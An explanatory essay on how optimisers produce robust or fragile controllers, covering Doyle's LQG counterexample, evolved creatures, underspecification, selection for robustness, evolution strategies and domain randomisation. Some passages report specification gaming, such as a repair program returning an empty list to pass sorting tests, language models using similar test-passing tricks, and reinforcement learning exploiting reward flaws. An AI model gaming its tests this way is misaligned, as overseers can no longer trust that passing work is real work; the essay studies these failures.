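dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + mu + w

y = x₁ + v

Here u is the command, y is the sensor reading, and w and v are random noise, with w of strength σ and v of strength 1. The motor's real strength divided by its modelled strength is m, so the engineer designs for m = 1. The engineer tries to minimise the long-run average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², where a larger q means tighter control.

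If sensors measure both variables, the optimal rule is u = −f(x₁ + x₂), with f = 2 + √(4 + q). Substituting it into the equations and looking for solutions that grow or shrink as e^(st) gives

s² + (mf − 2)s + 1 = 0.

The machine is stable if mf is greater than 2. Since f is always greater than 4, any m of at least one half is enough, consistent with the LQR guarantee.

With only the reading y, the same gain f multiplies the sum of the two estimates, and the filter corrects both estimates with a gain g = 2 + √(4 + σ). The machine and filter together have four variables, so s now obeys an equation of the fourth degree. Only its last two coefficients depend on m:

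f + g − 4 + 2(m − 1)fg and 1 + (1 − m)fg.

The machine is stable only if both are positive. The first limits how weak the motor can be, and the second becomes negative when m exceeds 1 + 1/(fg). The table shows how strong the motor can be before the machine becomes unstable.

| q and σ | f and g | Full state measured: stable if | State estimated: unstable if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.24 | m is above 0.47 | m is above 1.056 |
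| 96 | 12 | m is above 0.17 | m is above 1.007 |
| 9,996 | 102 | m is above 0.02 | m is above 1.0001 |

In the last row, a motor just over 0.01 per cent stronger than modelled makes the machine unstable. Holding this machine still at a distance x₁ from its target takes a push of exactly x₁. If the reading stays at x₁, the LQG controller settles on a command of fg/(1 + fg) times x₁. This is slightly too small to hold the machine still, and the shortfall lets it return to its target. If the motor is stronger than modelled by more than one part in fg, the push exceeds x₁ and the machine moves away from its target.

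Doyle noted that engineers often increased q or σ, believing this made a controller less sensitive to errors in the model. In this example, doing so makes the LQR controller more tolerant of such errors but the LQG controller much less tolerant. Better optimisation could not have helped, because the LQG controller is already the exact optimum. Its objective averages over random noise but uses only one value of m, so it does not penalise a design that would fail at m = 1.001.

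The example is unusual because the same noise w pushes both variables, so it does not show that LQG controllers are always fragile. If the engineer designs the filter as though disturbances were extremely strong and entered only through the motor, the LQG controller regains almost all of the LQR margin. A PID controller tuned by a simple rule also does well on this machine, remaining stable for any m above about a third. But it tolerates only 0.08 seconds of extra delay, compared with 0.13 for the LQG controller with q and σ at 1. Which is more robust depends on whether the engineer is more worried about motor strength or delay.

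### Tall creatures that fall over

In the early 1990s Karl Sims evolved both the bodies of simulated creatures, made of jointed blocks, and the simple neural networks that drove their joints. Lehman and colleagues recount that Sims scored the first land creatures on their average ground speed during ten simulated seconds, hoping for legs or snake-like movement. Instead, the creatures became tall and rigid, and fell over. Some added a somersault to travel further.

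Taller creatures can score higher simply by falling over. If a uniform pole of height h topples without its foot slipping, its centre moves sideways by h/2, so its average speed over ten seconds is h/20 per second, and doubling the height doubles the score. A more accurate simulator would not have removed the problem, because a real tower would also fall over. Sims instead changed the measurement, letting each creature collapse until its height stopped falling before scoring began.

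Correcting an objective can open another loophole. Peter Krcah evolved creatures to jump and scored them on the maximum height of their centre of gravity. Most of the successful ones were about 15 centimetres tall and jumped about 7 centimetres, but some were tall towers that never moved. Krcah then scored the height reached by the block that started lowest. The new winners had a heavy head on a long thin pole. They kicked off, fell head first and swung the foot of the pole high into the air, which scored nearly ten times as much as before without any jumping.

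Other cases in the collection look similar but needed a different fix. Some of Sims's swimmers twitched small body parts very fast, which caused arithmetic errors to build up in the simulator. These errors pushed the swimmers forward at impossible speeds. They would get no such push in real water, and Sims fixed the simulator. In another experiment, simulated agents had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The experimenters always alternated food and poison, so the agents' best networks ignored the objects and switched their response each time. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

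A program meant to repair faulty sorting software exploited a flaw in its objective. The tests checked only that the output was in order, so the program returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. Language models trained to pass tests sometimes use similar tricks.

Lehman and colleagues argue that the objectives given to optimisers leave out knowledge that experts take for granted. A person writing a walking rule doesn't think to forbid falling over as a way of travelling, but an optimiser can select any behaviour that the score allows. Their collection can't show how often this causes failures, because its 32 anecdotes were drawn from 90 submissions that researchers sent in because the results had surprised them. It also favours tricks that someone noticed. A design that travels by falling over is obvious to anyone watching, while a controller that gains a little from a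 loophole may pass as a good design.

### Designs that tie on the test score

If every test used the hill with d = 10, feedback with an integral term would score the same as the constant command, because neither leaves a steady error. Selecting by score would then not favour the feedback rule, even though it is the one that also works on other roads.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on fresh test data from the same source as the training data. One of their examples is forecasting an epidemic from its early stages. In a standard model, infected people pass on the disease at a rate β and stay infectious for T days on average. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people I follows

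dI/dt = (β − 1/T)I.

Early data therefore determine only the difference β − 1/T. A disease with β = 0.3 and T = 10 and one with β = 0.7 and T = 2 both grow at 0.2 per day, so they fit the early data equally well. But the model predicts that 30 per cent of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case, and fewer than 5 per cent in the second. The trained model's forecast can depend on the value of T at which the fitting began.

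The same team trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. On ordinary test images, their average accuracy was 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average was 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A classifier's accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on the corrupted ones. A larger and more accurate type of network had the same problem, and its accuracy varied most on images with altered contrast.

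Simple models can also fail outside their test conditions. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure from genetic data, each using a different selection from groups of closely related gene variants. The predictors performed almost equally well on British test subjects, but their performance varied much more on people from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship.

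Retraining with different seeds can also help show why a design fails. If the test rewards the wrong behaviour, all the copies should share the defect. For example, one network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious patches. These marks did predict cancer in its data, so every well-trained copy would tend to use them. If the copies score equally on the ordinary test but differ under stress, an extra test can identify the better ones without lowering the original score. D'Amour and colleagues studied prediction rather than control, but Gallagher and Beer's object-catching agents show that a training score can be a poor guide to controllers too.

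When designs score equally well, the outcome depends on where the search starts and which designs are easiest to find. This can work in the user's favour. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light, a task with a well-known hand-designed solution in which each light sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side. Lehman and colleagues report that many of the evolved robots spun their way towards the light instead. Far more controller settings produce spinning than produce the classic steering, which needs a delicate balance. Spinning also happened to be more robust, as it kept working at higher motor speeds, coped better with differences between individual robots and got stuck in corners less often.

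### Assumptions in hand-written designs

Hand-written controllers contain untested assumptions too. Archy's first controller was built on the assumption that a level body was always desirable, which was wrong on stairs. The design of the hand-made oscillator that ran at four different frequencies depended on nominally identical chips behaving alike. Even Doyle's fragile controller starts from equations that a person wrote, and it fails because one number in them is slightly wrong.

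Writing a method down lets other people inspect its assumptions. In Doyle's example, the motor's strength appears as a term in an equation, so anyone can replace it with a variable, m, and calculate how far m can change before the machine becomes unstable. The calculation takes about a page and doesn't require the machine. Researchers probed the signals in Thompson's circuit, monitored its power consumption and rebuilt it from other parts, but still could not identify the physical effect it uses to measure time, so no one could have listed the conditions it needed by inspecting it.

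But somebody still has to inspect the design. The equations of LQG control were open to everyone, yet engineers were raising q and σ to improve their designs before Doyle's example showed that this could make them worse. Some guarantees are also possible for an opaque design. The researchers who studied Thompson's circuit could not explain it, but they did establish that it returns to the same kind of fixed logic state every time the input wave goes high. Errors therefore have little chance to build up from one cycle to the next, and the circuit is very unlikely to fail merely because it has been running for a long time.

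## How strongly does selection favour robustness?

Thompson's proposal to score each circuit on about ten chips at different temperatures rests on the assumption that a harsher test selects a sturdier design. In a more ambitious version of the idea, the engineer replaces the list of requirements with an environment in which only designs with the desired behaviour can last, much as a cold climate leaves only the animals that can stand the cold. A reader who replied to Kennaway's argument about models cautioned that an evolved control system copes with disturbances only if the selection pressure was strong enough. A hardship that occurs rarely, or does a candidate little harm, barely changes the scores.

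### Two walkers and a shove

Suppose an optimiser is choosing between two walking robots. The robust one scores 0.98 with or without a shove. The fragile one is slightly faster and scores 1.00, but if someone shoves it, it falls and scores 0. If a shove comes in a fraction p of trials, the fragile robot averages 1 − p, so it has the better average whenever p is below 0.02. With one shove in a hundred trials it averages 0.99, and an optimiser that keeps it has correctly maximised the average score. More trials would only confirm that choice, so an engineer who cannot tolerate a fall has to change the objective, perhaps to the worst score.

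At p = 0.03 the fragile walker averages 0.97 and the robust one is better, but the optimiser compares them on only a sample of trials. The chance of no shove in 20 trials is 0.97²⁰, or 54 per cent, and the fragile walker then averages 1.00 and wins. A single shove lowers its average to 0.95, and it loses. A test of 20 trials therefore selects the wrong walker slightly more than half the time.

Suppose there are n trials. The fragile walker gets about 0.03n shoves on average and wins if it gets fewer than 0.02n, a gap of about 0.01n. The number of shoves has a standard deviation of √(n × 0.03 × 0.97), or about 0.17√n. The gap grows in proportion to n and the standard deviation only in proportion to √n, so enough trials will make the fragile walker unlikely to win. For it to win about one time in 20, the gap must be about 1.64 standard deviations, which makes n roughly 800. The exact chances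 are as follows.

| Trials per walker | Chance that the fragile walker scores higher |
|---|---|
| 20 | 54% |
| 100 | 19% |
| 200 | 15% |
| 800 | 3% |

The AIBO team took about two minutes to run three trials. At that pace, 800 trials for a single gait would take nearly nine hours.

The required number is proportional to p(1 − p)/(p − 0.02)², so it rises steeply as the two averages approach each other. At p = 0.021 it is about 56,000. Choosing the fragile walker by mistake at that value lowers the average score by only 0.001. An engineer who cares about the average can ignore that loss, but the mistake still matters to one who cares about falls, because the fragile walker falls at every shove.

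Shoving the robots more often is more efficient. If half the trials include a shove, the fragile walker averages 0.5, and its chance of going 20 trials without a shove is about one in a million. Domain randomisation can increase selection pressure in this way. It also changes the objective, since the optimiser will select the robust walker even for a place where shoves come less than 2 per cent of the time.

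### Why the best of many candidates is often a lucky one

Most optimisers compare far more than two candidates. A larger population offers more designs to choose from, but it also makes it more likely that a fragile one will score highly by luck. If ten fragile walkers each get their own 20 trials at p = 0.03, there is a more than 99.9 per cent chance that at least one is never shoved, so a fragile walker almost always comes top. With 800 trials each, at least one of the ten still beats the robust walker 28 per cent of the time, and with a hundred fragile walkers the figure is 96 per cent. Reducing that 96 per cent to 5 per cent would take between 2,500 and 3,000 trials for each candidate.

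The problem gets worse if the optimiser never retests its winners. Quality-diversity algorithms search for a collection of good solutions that behave differently, such as one gait for each combination of legs. For each kind of behaviour, the usual version keeps a candidate until another scores higher. A sensor glitch can therefore give a slow controller a high score and a place in the collection, and then only an even luckier candidate can replace it (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, *Extract-QD Framework*, 2025). The recorded scores drift upwards until they are unrealistic. According to *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023), collections built from single evaluations end up containing mostly lucky candidates that perform below their recorded scores. In the walking example, a fragile walker with a recorded score of 1.00 would keep its place permanently, because the robust one never scores more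 than 0.98.

Flageat and colleagues propose using a quarter of each generation's tests to retest candidates already in the collection. Of 128 tests, 96 go to new candidates and 32 to old ones, and each new result is added to the candidate's record. On standard benchmarks, this did at least as well as the best existing method for each task. Testing every new candidate many times is simpler but uses many more tests, and it can discard fragile candidates whose descendants would have been good.

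Retesting cannot settle a real trade-off between speed and reliability. A controller that walks very fast but sometimes falls may be the wrong choice even if its score is accurate. Flageat and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, in which the user has to state how much extra speed would justify a given loss of reliability.

### Mutation and environment

Biologists have studied the strength of selection for robustness since the 1940s, when Conrad Waddington noticed that wild animals of one species vary much less in form than most mutant strains do. He called this buffering of development canalization. Under Hermisson and Wagner's definition of canalization in *Evolution of Phenotypic Robustness*, a trait is robust to a source of variation if it varies less than it would in some stated set of alternatives. The main division is between genetic sources, chiefly mutation, and environmental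 ones, such as temperature or chance events during development. In a robot, a mutation changes the controller's parameters, and a shove is an environmental source of variation.

An upper limit on selection for either kind of robustness comes from Proulx and Phillips (2005), in *The Opportunity for Canalization and the Evolution of Genetic Networks*. Let an individual that suffers no perturbation have fitness 1, and let w̄ be the average fitness of the population. The difference, L = 1 − w̄, is the load, or what the perturbation costs the population. Now suppose a new gene protects its carriers completely. It raises their fitness from w̄ to 1, but mutation disables the gene itself in a fraction μ_c of offspring. Its advantage s is therefore at most

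s ≤ (1 − μ_c)/w̄ − 1 ≈ L − μ_c.

The benefit of a protective gene can't exceed the loss the perturbation was causing. For an environmental perturbation that strikes individuals separately, this loss, or load, is the perturbation's frequency multiplied by the loss each time it strikes. In the shove example, the frequency is 0.03 and a shove removes the whole score, so perfect protection adds about 0.03. The robust walker gives up 0.02 of its speed for this protection, which leaves the advantage of 0.01 found earlier.

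The load from mutation is usually far smaller. Suppose mutation damages a gene in a fraction μ of offspring each generation, and a damaged copy reduces fitness by h. Damaged copies build up until selection removes them as fast as mutation makes them, which happens when their frequency is μ/h. The average loss of fitness is then (μ/h) × h = μ. This loss doesn't depend on how harmful each mutation is, because selection removes severe mutations quickly and lets mild ones accumulate.

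With μ at 1 in 100,000, the load from one gene is 0.00001, about 3,000 times less than the load from the shove. A spare copy of the gene could remove at most that much load, but mutation damages the spare just as often, so the net advantage is zero. For organisms that carry two copies of each gene, Proulx and Phillips find that a modifier that makes one working copy sufficient can have an advantage of at most about μ. Chance outweighs such a small advantage in any population much smaller than 1/μ, or 100,000 individuals, for much the same reason that 20 trials were too few to tell the two walkers apart.

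Large networks are the exception. If n genes each contribute separately to fitness, the load is about nμ, and one gene that protected them all could have an advantage nearly that large. With 100 genes this is about 0.001. Heat shock proteins, which help many other proteins to fold, may be such a case. Proulx and Phillips calculate that one with around 100 partners could spread by selection even in a population of about 2,000, if its protection were perfect. The load also depends on the structure of the network. If any one of several genes can do the whole job, the load is only the mutation rate of the least mutable one, so further protection would bring almost no advantage.

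The same is true of environmental robustness. If a new walker survived nine out of ten shoves, the load would fall from 0.03 to 0.003, and any further improvement that reduced speed by more than 0.003 would be selected against. So selection for robustness weakens as robustness improves, usually well before the design can survive everything.

Selection is stronger when a shock hits a whole generation at once. Suppose that in 2 per cent of generations the floor is slippery for everyone, and that fragile walkers score 0.1 in those generations and 1.00 otherwise. Their ordinary average is 0.982, slightly above the robust walker's 0.98. But if robots leave offspring in proportion to their scores, the size of a lineage depends on the product of its scores over the generations, so the relevant average is the geometric mean. For fragile walkers this is 0.1^0.02, or 0.955, which is below the robust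 walker's 0.98. After 100 generations with two slippery ones, the ratio of fragile to robust walkers has fallen to about a thirteenth of its starting value. Proulx and Phillips note that such shocks can also favour the opposite strategy, in which one genotype produces several kinds of offspring at random so that some suit whatever conditions arise.

Their formula gives a maximum. It leaves out whether a suitable gene can arise and what side effects it would have, and it applies only while the gene is rare. The contrast between the two kinds of robustness is nevertheless widely accepted. *Why and how genetic canalization evolves in gene regulatory networks* describes environmental robustness as easy to explain by natural selection and genetic robustness as less straightforward.

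### When mutations are frequent

When most offspring carry mutations, selection for tolerating them can outweigh selection for fast replication. *Evolution of mutational robustness* (Wilke and Adami, 2003) gives a simple example with two strains, A and B. One mutation in ten is harmless in strain A, and one in five is harmless in strain B. All other mutations are lethal. If half of all offspring carry a mutation, 55 per cent of A's offspring survive and 60 per cent of B's, so B grows about 10 per cent faster. If nearly all offspring carry one, B grows twice as fast.

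Now suppose A reproduces 1.5 times as fast as B. A wins by 0.825 to 0.6 when half the offspring are mutants, but B wins by 0.2 to 0.15 when all of them are. B gains the advantage once more than about 91 per cent of offspring carry a mutation. Strain A is like the fragile walker, except that mutations rather than shoves disrupt it.

Experiments have confirmed the effect in digital organisms, which are small computer programs that copy themselves with random errors and compete for processor time. Wilke and Adami describe a study that took 40 evolved strains and let each evolve for another 1,000 generations at a low mutation rate and, separately, at a high one. The experimenters then chose the 12 pairs of descendants with the largest difference in copying speed and had the two strains in each pair compete. The strain from the low rate copied itself at least 50 per cent faster in every pair,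 and more than ten times faster in two. It won every contest at low mutation rates and lost every contest at high ones. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", because the strains that win at high mutation rates sit on a low, broad peak of fitness, where a small change in the genes does little harm.

This does not contradict Proulx and Phillips, but identifies a condition under which selection is strong. If every mutation were harmful and each genome acquired one on average, mean fitness would be e⁻¹ of the maximum, a load of 63 per cent. Some RNA viruses mutate at about that rate. In 2003 Wilke and Adami knew of no clear experimental proof that virus strains outcompete others by being more robust. *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* reports that later laboratory work extended the digital experiments to phages, the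 viruses that infect bacteria. Selection for robustness should weaken if several viruses infect one cell, since an intact gene from one can make up for a damaged gene in another. The same reasoning applies to a gene network with built-in spares. *Evolution of mutational robustness in an RNA virus* describes a test of this prediction on the phage φ6.

The effect of population size is less clear. In *Effects of Population Size and Mutation Rate*, Elena, Wilke and colleagues (2007) evolved 160 populations for 10,000 generations in Avida, a widely used platform for digital organisms. Robustness to mutation tended to rise with the mutation rate but to fall with population size, although one might expect large populations to become more robust because luck matters less in them. Part of the fall arose because larger populations reached higher fitness, and fitter organisms were less robust. An earlier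 hypothesis had predicted the fall for a different reason. Large populations are good at removing harmful mutants, and masking the damage hinders their removal, whereas small populations do better by masking it.

A later set of Avida runs, in *The effect of genetic robustness on evolvability in digital organisms*, used populations of 100, 1,000 and 50,000, and again found more robustness at high mutation rates but no direct effect of population size. That analysis covered only the 62 of 180 lineages that had evolved the ability to do four set tasks. In the laboratory, *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations* (2007) found that selection favours robust proteins when the population is large enough. A large population holds many versions of a working protein at once, and the versions with more working neighbours leave more descendants. Small populations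 may need a different sort of robustness, because they lose beneficial mutations when slightly harmful ones spread by chance. A mathematical model in *Evolution of drift robustness in small populations* supports the idea that they evolve genomes that resist this decay.

The agreement on mutation rate matters more for engineers, because artificial evolution often uses high rates. Thompson's offspring carried 2.7 mutations on average, so about 93 per cent of them would have had at least one. Thompson also copied the best string unchanged, which weakens the effect by protecting that string from mutation. A circuit that tolerates changed bits will not necessarily tolerate a cold chip.

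### Robustness as a by-product

Selection for something else may also produce robustness, and then the limit on robustness's direct advantage no longer matters. This possibility was central to an old dispute about dominance, over why organisms with one working and one broken copy of a gene often seem almost normal. Ronald Fisher argued in 1928 that selection had favoured other genes that hide the damage. Sewall Wright thought this selection was too weak and explained dominance by the chemistry of enzymes. The output of a chain of reactions rises with the activity of any one enzyme and then levels off. If selection favours high output, organisms end up on the level part of the curve, where losing half an enzyme's activity makes little difference to output.

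Hermisson and Wagner call robustness adaptive if selection favoured it for its own sake, and intrinsic if it was a by-product of some other trait. They propose distinguishing the two by comparing an organism with mutants that have the same form and are at least as fit. If the organism is more robust than these mutants, its robustness is probably adaptive. Later work on metabolism strengthened Wright's case, though Hermisson and Wagner think biologists have dismissed Fisher's too readily.

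In *Waddington's canalization revisited*, Siegal and Bergman (2002) simulated by-product robustness in networks of ten genes. Each gene's product can raise or lower the activity of the others, and a table of numbers w_ij gives the strength of each effect. Starting from a fixed pattern of activity, the simulation repeatedly applies

s_i(t + 1) = f(Σ_j w_ij s_j(t)),

where s_i is the activity of gene i and f is an S-shaped curve that keeps it between −1 and 1. If the pattern settles down within 100 steps, the settled pattern is the organism's form. If it keeps changing, development has failed and the organism dies.

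A population of 500 such networks then evolved for 400 generations. To measure sensitivity, Siegal and Bergman replaced one number in the table at random and recorded how much the final pattern changed. Sensitivity fell quickly when selection favoured a particular pattern, and about as quickly when they weakened that selection. It still fell when any stable pattern was acceptable. Robustness evolved even when they let every pair keep trying until one offspring developed properly, which removed the advantage of parents whose offspring were more often stable. In networks with three-quarters of the possible connections, the share of mutations that left development stable rose from 73 to 95 per cent. Sparser networks became less robust.

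These runs still involved selection, because unstable networks always died. A barely stable table of numbers will often produce unstable offspring, so repeated screening leaves tables with some margin of stability. The simulation removes only the need for selection towards an ideal form. Siegal and Bergman admit that it's hard to imagine a natural population in which stability matters and form does not, but they argue that the same process would operate alongside ordinary selection.

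For machines, the most useful by-product may be feedback. Proulx and Phillips point out that feedback can counter both environmental changes and mutations, provided the mutation changes an amount and leaves the loop's structure intact. In the cruise control example, a high gain reduces the effects of the slope and the drag coefficient equally, but feedback cannot correct a reversed command, which changes the loop's structure. A population that evolved feedback because roads vary would also tolerate many mutations without further adaptation. It is less certain that a population that tolerates mutations would also tolerate varied roads.

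### Scoring a cloud of controllers

One family of optimisers, called evolution strategies, selects for tolerance of mutations directly. The version that Tim Salimans and colleagues introduced in 2017 keeps a single controller θ. In each round it makes many copies, adds a little random noise to every number in each copy, and scores them all. It then moves θ in the direction of the noise that went with high scores. In the notation used earlier, it maximises

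J(θ) = E[R(θ + σε, c)],

where ε is random noise, σ sets its size and c is drawn from the test conditions D. The score therefore belongs to a cloud of controllers around θ.

Suppose a controller has one adjustable number. One setting scores 1.0 but works only within 0.01 on either side, and another scores 0.9 and works within 0.1. If σ is 0.02, only 38 per cent of the cloud lands on the narrow peak, which therefore averages 0.38, while the broad peak holds nearly all of the cloud and averages about 0.9. If σ is 0.002, the cloud fits on either peak, and the narrow one has the higher average. Because σ is fixed in this version, the optimiser cannot shrink the cloud to fit a narrow peak.

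*ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) shows that a cloud of controllers can score well on average even though the controller at its centre scores worst of all. This happens on a ring-shaped hill, where a large cloud settles with its centre over the hole in the middle.

They then compared three optimisers on a simulated humanoid whose controller had about 167,000 adjustable numbers. The optimisers were the evolution strategy, with σ at 0.02; a genetic algorithm, which is a form of artificial evolution like the one used on AIBO; and TRPO, a reinforcement learning method that never perturbs the controller's numbers at random. All three produced walkers that scored about 6,000. The team took ten controllers from each method, made 1,000 randomly altered copies of each, and divided the copies' median score by the original's. Controllers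 from the evolution strategy kept significantly more of their performance than the others. Those from the genetic algorithm kept the least, even when the alterations were reduced to about a ninth of the size to match the mutations they had evolved with.

The genetic algorithm ranked 12,501 candidates in each generation on an average of only five noisy trials each, so candidates had many chances to rank first by luck. The evolution strategy pools 10,000 trials to choose one direction, so a single lucky copy has little influence. The experiment did not separate the effect of this difference from that of σ. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) questions whether the method is distinctive. It argues that an evolution strategy with many adjustable numbers approaches the older technique of changing the numbers slightly and measuring the slope of the score, and that both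 follow the ordinary gradient when σ is small. The humanoid results suggest that 0.02 was not small enough for this to hold.

None of this requires the controller to survive a shove, because a shove changes the conditions c and the noise ε changes only the controller. If D contains no shoves, J(θ) is the same whether or not the robot would fall if shoved. When every cruise control test uses the same hill (d = 10, a = 1), noise of 0.02 gives the constant command an average error of about 0.016, well below the feedback rule's 0.1. Scoring a cloud therefore still favours the constant command, even though it fails on a flat road.

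Noise can still make selection favour feedback. If the optimiser can combine the two rules as u = b − Kx, it can set b to −10 and cancel the hill. The remaining error comes from the noise in b, and feedback divides that error by 1 + K. Raising K from 0 to 99 improves the score and leaves the car only 0.1 off on a flat road. But the score improves by at most 0.016, because the noise worsened it by only that much. If half the tests used a flat road, the best constant command would be wrong by 5 on both roads, and feedback would improve the score by about 300 times as much.

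Lehman and colleagues left open whether controllers that tolerate changes to their parameters also tolerate other disturbances. Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found that they partly do. They used a related method that trains a controller to do well under the worst small change to its parameters, whereas an evolution strategy trains it to do well on average across such changes. In a simple navigation task, ordinary training produced a path that squeezed between two obstacles, while their method produced a path that kept a safer distance. In simulated walking and running tasks, their method's controllers also held up better when the experimenters changed the commands, the physics or the reward.

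Lee and Yoon's proof covers only altered commands. Changing a controller's parameters changes its commands, so if the reward stays the same when the parameters change, it should also withstand some errors in the commands. The controller tolerates command errors of at most about ‖J‖E, where E is the size of the tolerated parameter change and J here measures how strongly the commands respond to the parameters. This is an upper bound, so it doesn't guarantee a large tolerance. For altered physics, Lee and Yoon offer an informal argument and experiments. In the cruise control equation, a wrong command and a steeper slope have exactly the same effect, so a controller that tolerates a command error of 0.1 also tolerates a slope that is off by 0.1. A hard shove is a much larger change, and it may put the robot in a position that no small command error would have led to.

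Tolerance of altered parameters also may not protect against a badly chosen objective. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) applied an evolution strategy to language models with billions of parameters, using only 30 perturbed copies per round. Reinforcement learning tended to exploit flaws in the reward unless the researchers added a penalty, whereas the evolution strategy kept the models' behaviour reasonable. A commenter on the LessWrong post *replacing rl w parameter based evolutionary strategies* doubted that this would hold in general, because a strategy that exploits a flaw might still work after small changes to its parameters. Sims's tall creatures support this doubt, since a tower that is 1 per cent shorter still falls over and scores only 1 per cent less.

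## Does training under varied conditions make controllers robust?

An evolution strategy adds random noise to the controller. Engineers can instead vary the simulator between trials, so that a controller has to work on many slightly different versions of the robot and its surroundings. This widens D, the collection of conditions that training draws from.

Evolutionary roboticists tried training under varied conditions in the 1990s because testing on real robots was slow. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, cites a small wheeled robot that took 65 hours to evolve collision avoidance. A simulator is faster, but an optimiser may exploit its errors, as happened with Sims's swimmers.

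### Jakobi's minimal simulations

Jakobi accepted that the simulator would be inaccurate and tried to stop controllers from exploiting its errors. The designer first lists the interactions between robot and environment that are sufficient for the task, such as how the wheels respond to the motors. Jakobi calls these the base set, and the simulator models them roughly. Everything else in the simulator is an implementation aspect, included only because the program needs some value there.

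Implementation aspects and modelled interactions both change at random from trial to trial, but by different amounts. Implementation aspects vary so much that a controller relying on them cannot score well on every trial. The modelled interactions vary only a little, by about as much as the designer thinks the model may be wrong.

Suppose a simulated robot must turn at the end of a corridor that is always 50 centimetres long. A controller could turn after travelling 50 centimetres, without sensing the junction. If the length varies between 40 and 60 centimetres, this controller will often turn too early or too late, and one that responds to the walls will score better on average. Selection then favours controllers that ignore the exact length. Jakobi admits that it may be hard to ensure that the random versions of an implementation aspect have nothing in common. He argues only that it should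 be much easier to evolve controllers that ignore a sufficiently unreliable feature than controllers that exploit it.

Adding the same amount of noise to every trial doesn't make controllers robust, because they can evolve to depend on it. In experiments that Jakobi and colleagues reported in 1995, the simulator was noisier than the real robot. Some controllers evolved to use the extra noise, which was random from moment to moment but present in every trial. These controllers scored well in simulation and failed badly on the robot. Jakobi therefore recommends changing the noise level between trials as well.

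### Tests on three robots

The first robot was a Khepera, a wheeled robot less than 6 centimetres across with eight infrared sensors. It drove down a corridor, passed a light on one side and had to turn towards that side at a T-junction. Jakobi's simulator, about 300 lines of code, represented the junction as two separate corridors. When the simulated robot reached the end of the first, the program moved it to the middle of the second, facing the wall.

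This left a solid wall behind the robot, where a real maze has an opening. Jakobi made the sensor readings from that stretch of wall unreliable. In some trials they were at their maximum, in others low, and in others random. He also varied the corridor's width from 13 to 23 centimetres and added random offsets of up to 1 centimetre a second to the wheel speeds, which made the robot curve when it should have gone straight. Each controller's fitness was its average over ten trials.

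A run took about four hours and simulated more than 17 months of testing. Jakobi then ran one evolved controller 60 times on the real robot, and it took the correct turn every time. Twenty of those trials were in a corridor 11 centimetres wide, narrower than any in the simulator, so the controller tolerated conditions slightly outside its training range.

The second test used a camera that moved around an arena on an overhead frame, as though it were a wheeled robot. It had to approach a white triangle and avoid a white square. Earlier controllers, evolved on the machine itself, succeeded about 80 per cent of the time in suitable lighting but failed completely when the researchers switched on a set of lamps flashing at different rates.

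Jakobi relied on only one fact about the image. On a brightness scale from 0 to 15, points on the black walls read between 0 and 13 and points on the white shapes read 14 or 15. Depending on the trial, the values flickered within those limits, changed as the robot turned, or stayed constant. Points on the floor and ceiling could have any value, so controllers had to ignore them. Under the disco lights, the evolved controller reached the triangle in 195 of 200 trials. In three of the five failures it ran out of time, and in another Jakobi was blocking the light.

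These are strong results, but they do not isolate the effect of random variation. Jakobi replaced the type of network used in the earlier work because it never evolved to score reliably in the varied simulator, so some of the improvement may come from the new network. Jakobi also does not report running the same simulations without the variation. The failed runs also show that too much variation can prevent any good controller from evolving.

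The third robot had eight legs and sixteen motors. Jakobi's *Running Across the Reality Gap* describes a simulator that was accurate only for good walking. It calculated the speed of each side of the body by adding up the movements of its legs, giving more weight to legs closer to the ground. This is physically wrong, because a leg in the air doesn't push the robot. But robots scored highest when they kept the legs moving the wrong way high in the air and pressed the others to the ground, which is also how to walk well on a real floor. The simulator was least accurate when robots dragged their bellies or their legs clashed, and good walkers avoid both.

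The eight-legged robot's controllers evolved in a simulator without random variation. On the real robot, they walked, turned away from obstacles and backed off after collisions, though Jakobi gives no trial counts. The result supports Jakobi's advice to model only what the task needs, but it does not show whether randomness makes controllers robust.

Thompson and Layzell (2000) pursued robustness in evolved electronics in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, as Thompson had proposed after the tone experiment. Tech Briefs describes engineers who instead evolved separate circuits for different temperatures. A logic gate evolved at 27 °C gave a spurious response that grew as the temperature rose to 180 °C, so they evolved another gate at 180 °C. To cover a very wide range, they proposed evolving several circuits, each for a small part of it. No single design then has to work across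 the whole range, but something must measure the temperature and switch circuits.

### Domain randomisation today

Domain randomisation applies much the same idea to reinforcement learning for legged robots. At the start of each episode, the program randomly picks properties of the floor, body and motors from ranges that the engineers chose, and it usually adds pushes during the episode. The table compares the ranges in *KiRAS* (2026), which trained a controller for a small quadruped called Solo-8, with those in *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control* (Long, Yu and colleagues, 2024), which trained quadrupeds made by the company Unitree.

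| What varies | *KiRAS* | Long and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Friction coefficient of the ground | 0.5 to 1.25 | 0.2 to 2.75 |
| Joint stiffness, relative to normal | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Change in body mass | −0.5 to 0.25 kg | not listed |
| Shift in centre of mass, per axis | −2 to 5 cm | not listed |
| Delay before a command takes effect | 0 to 15 ms | varied, range not listed |
| Bounciness of the ground | not listed | 0 to 1 |
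| Pushes | up to 0.1 m/s, every 5 s | forces of up to 100 N |

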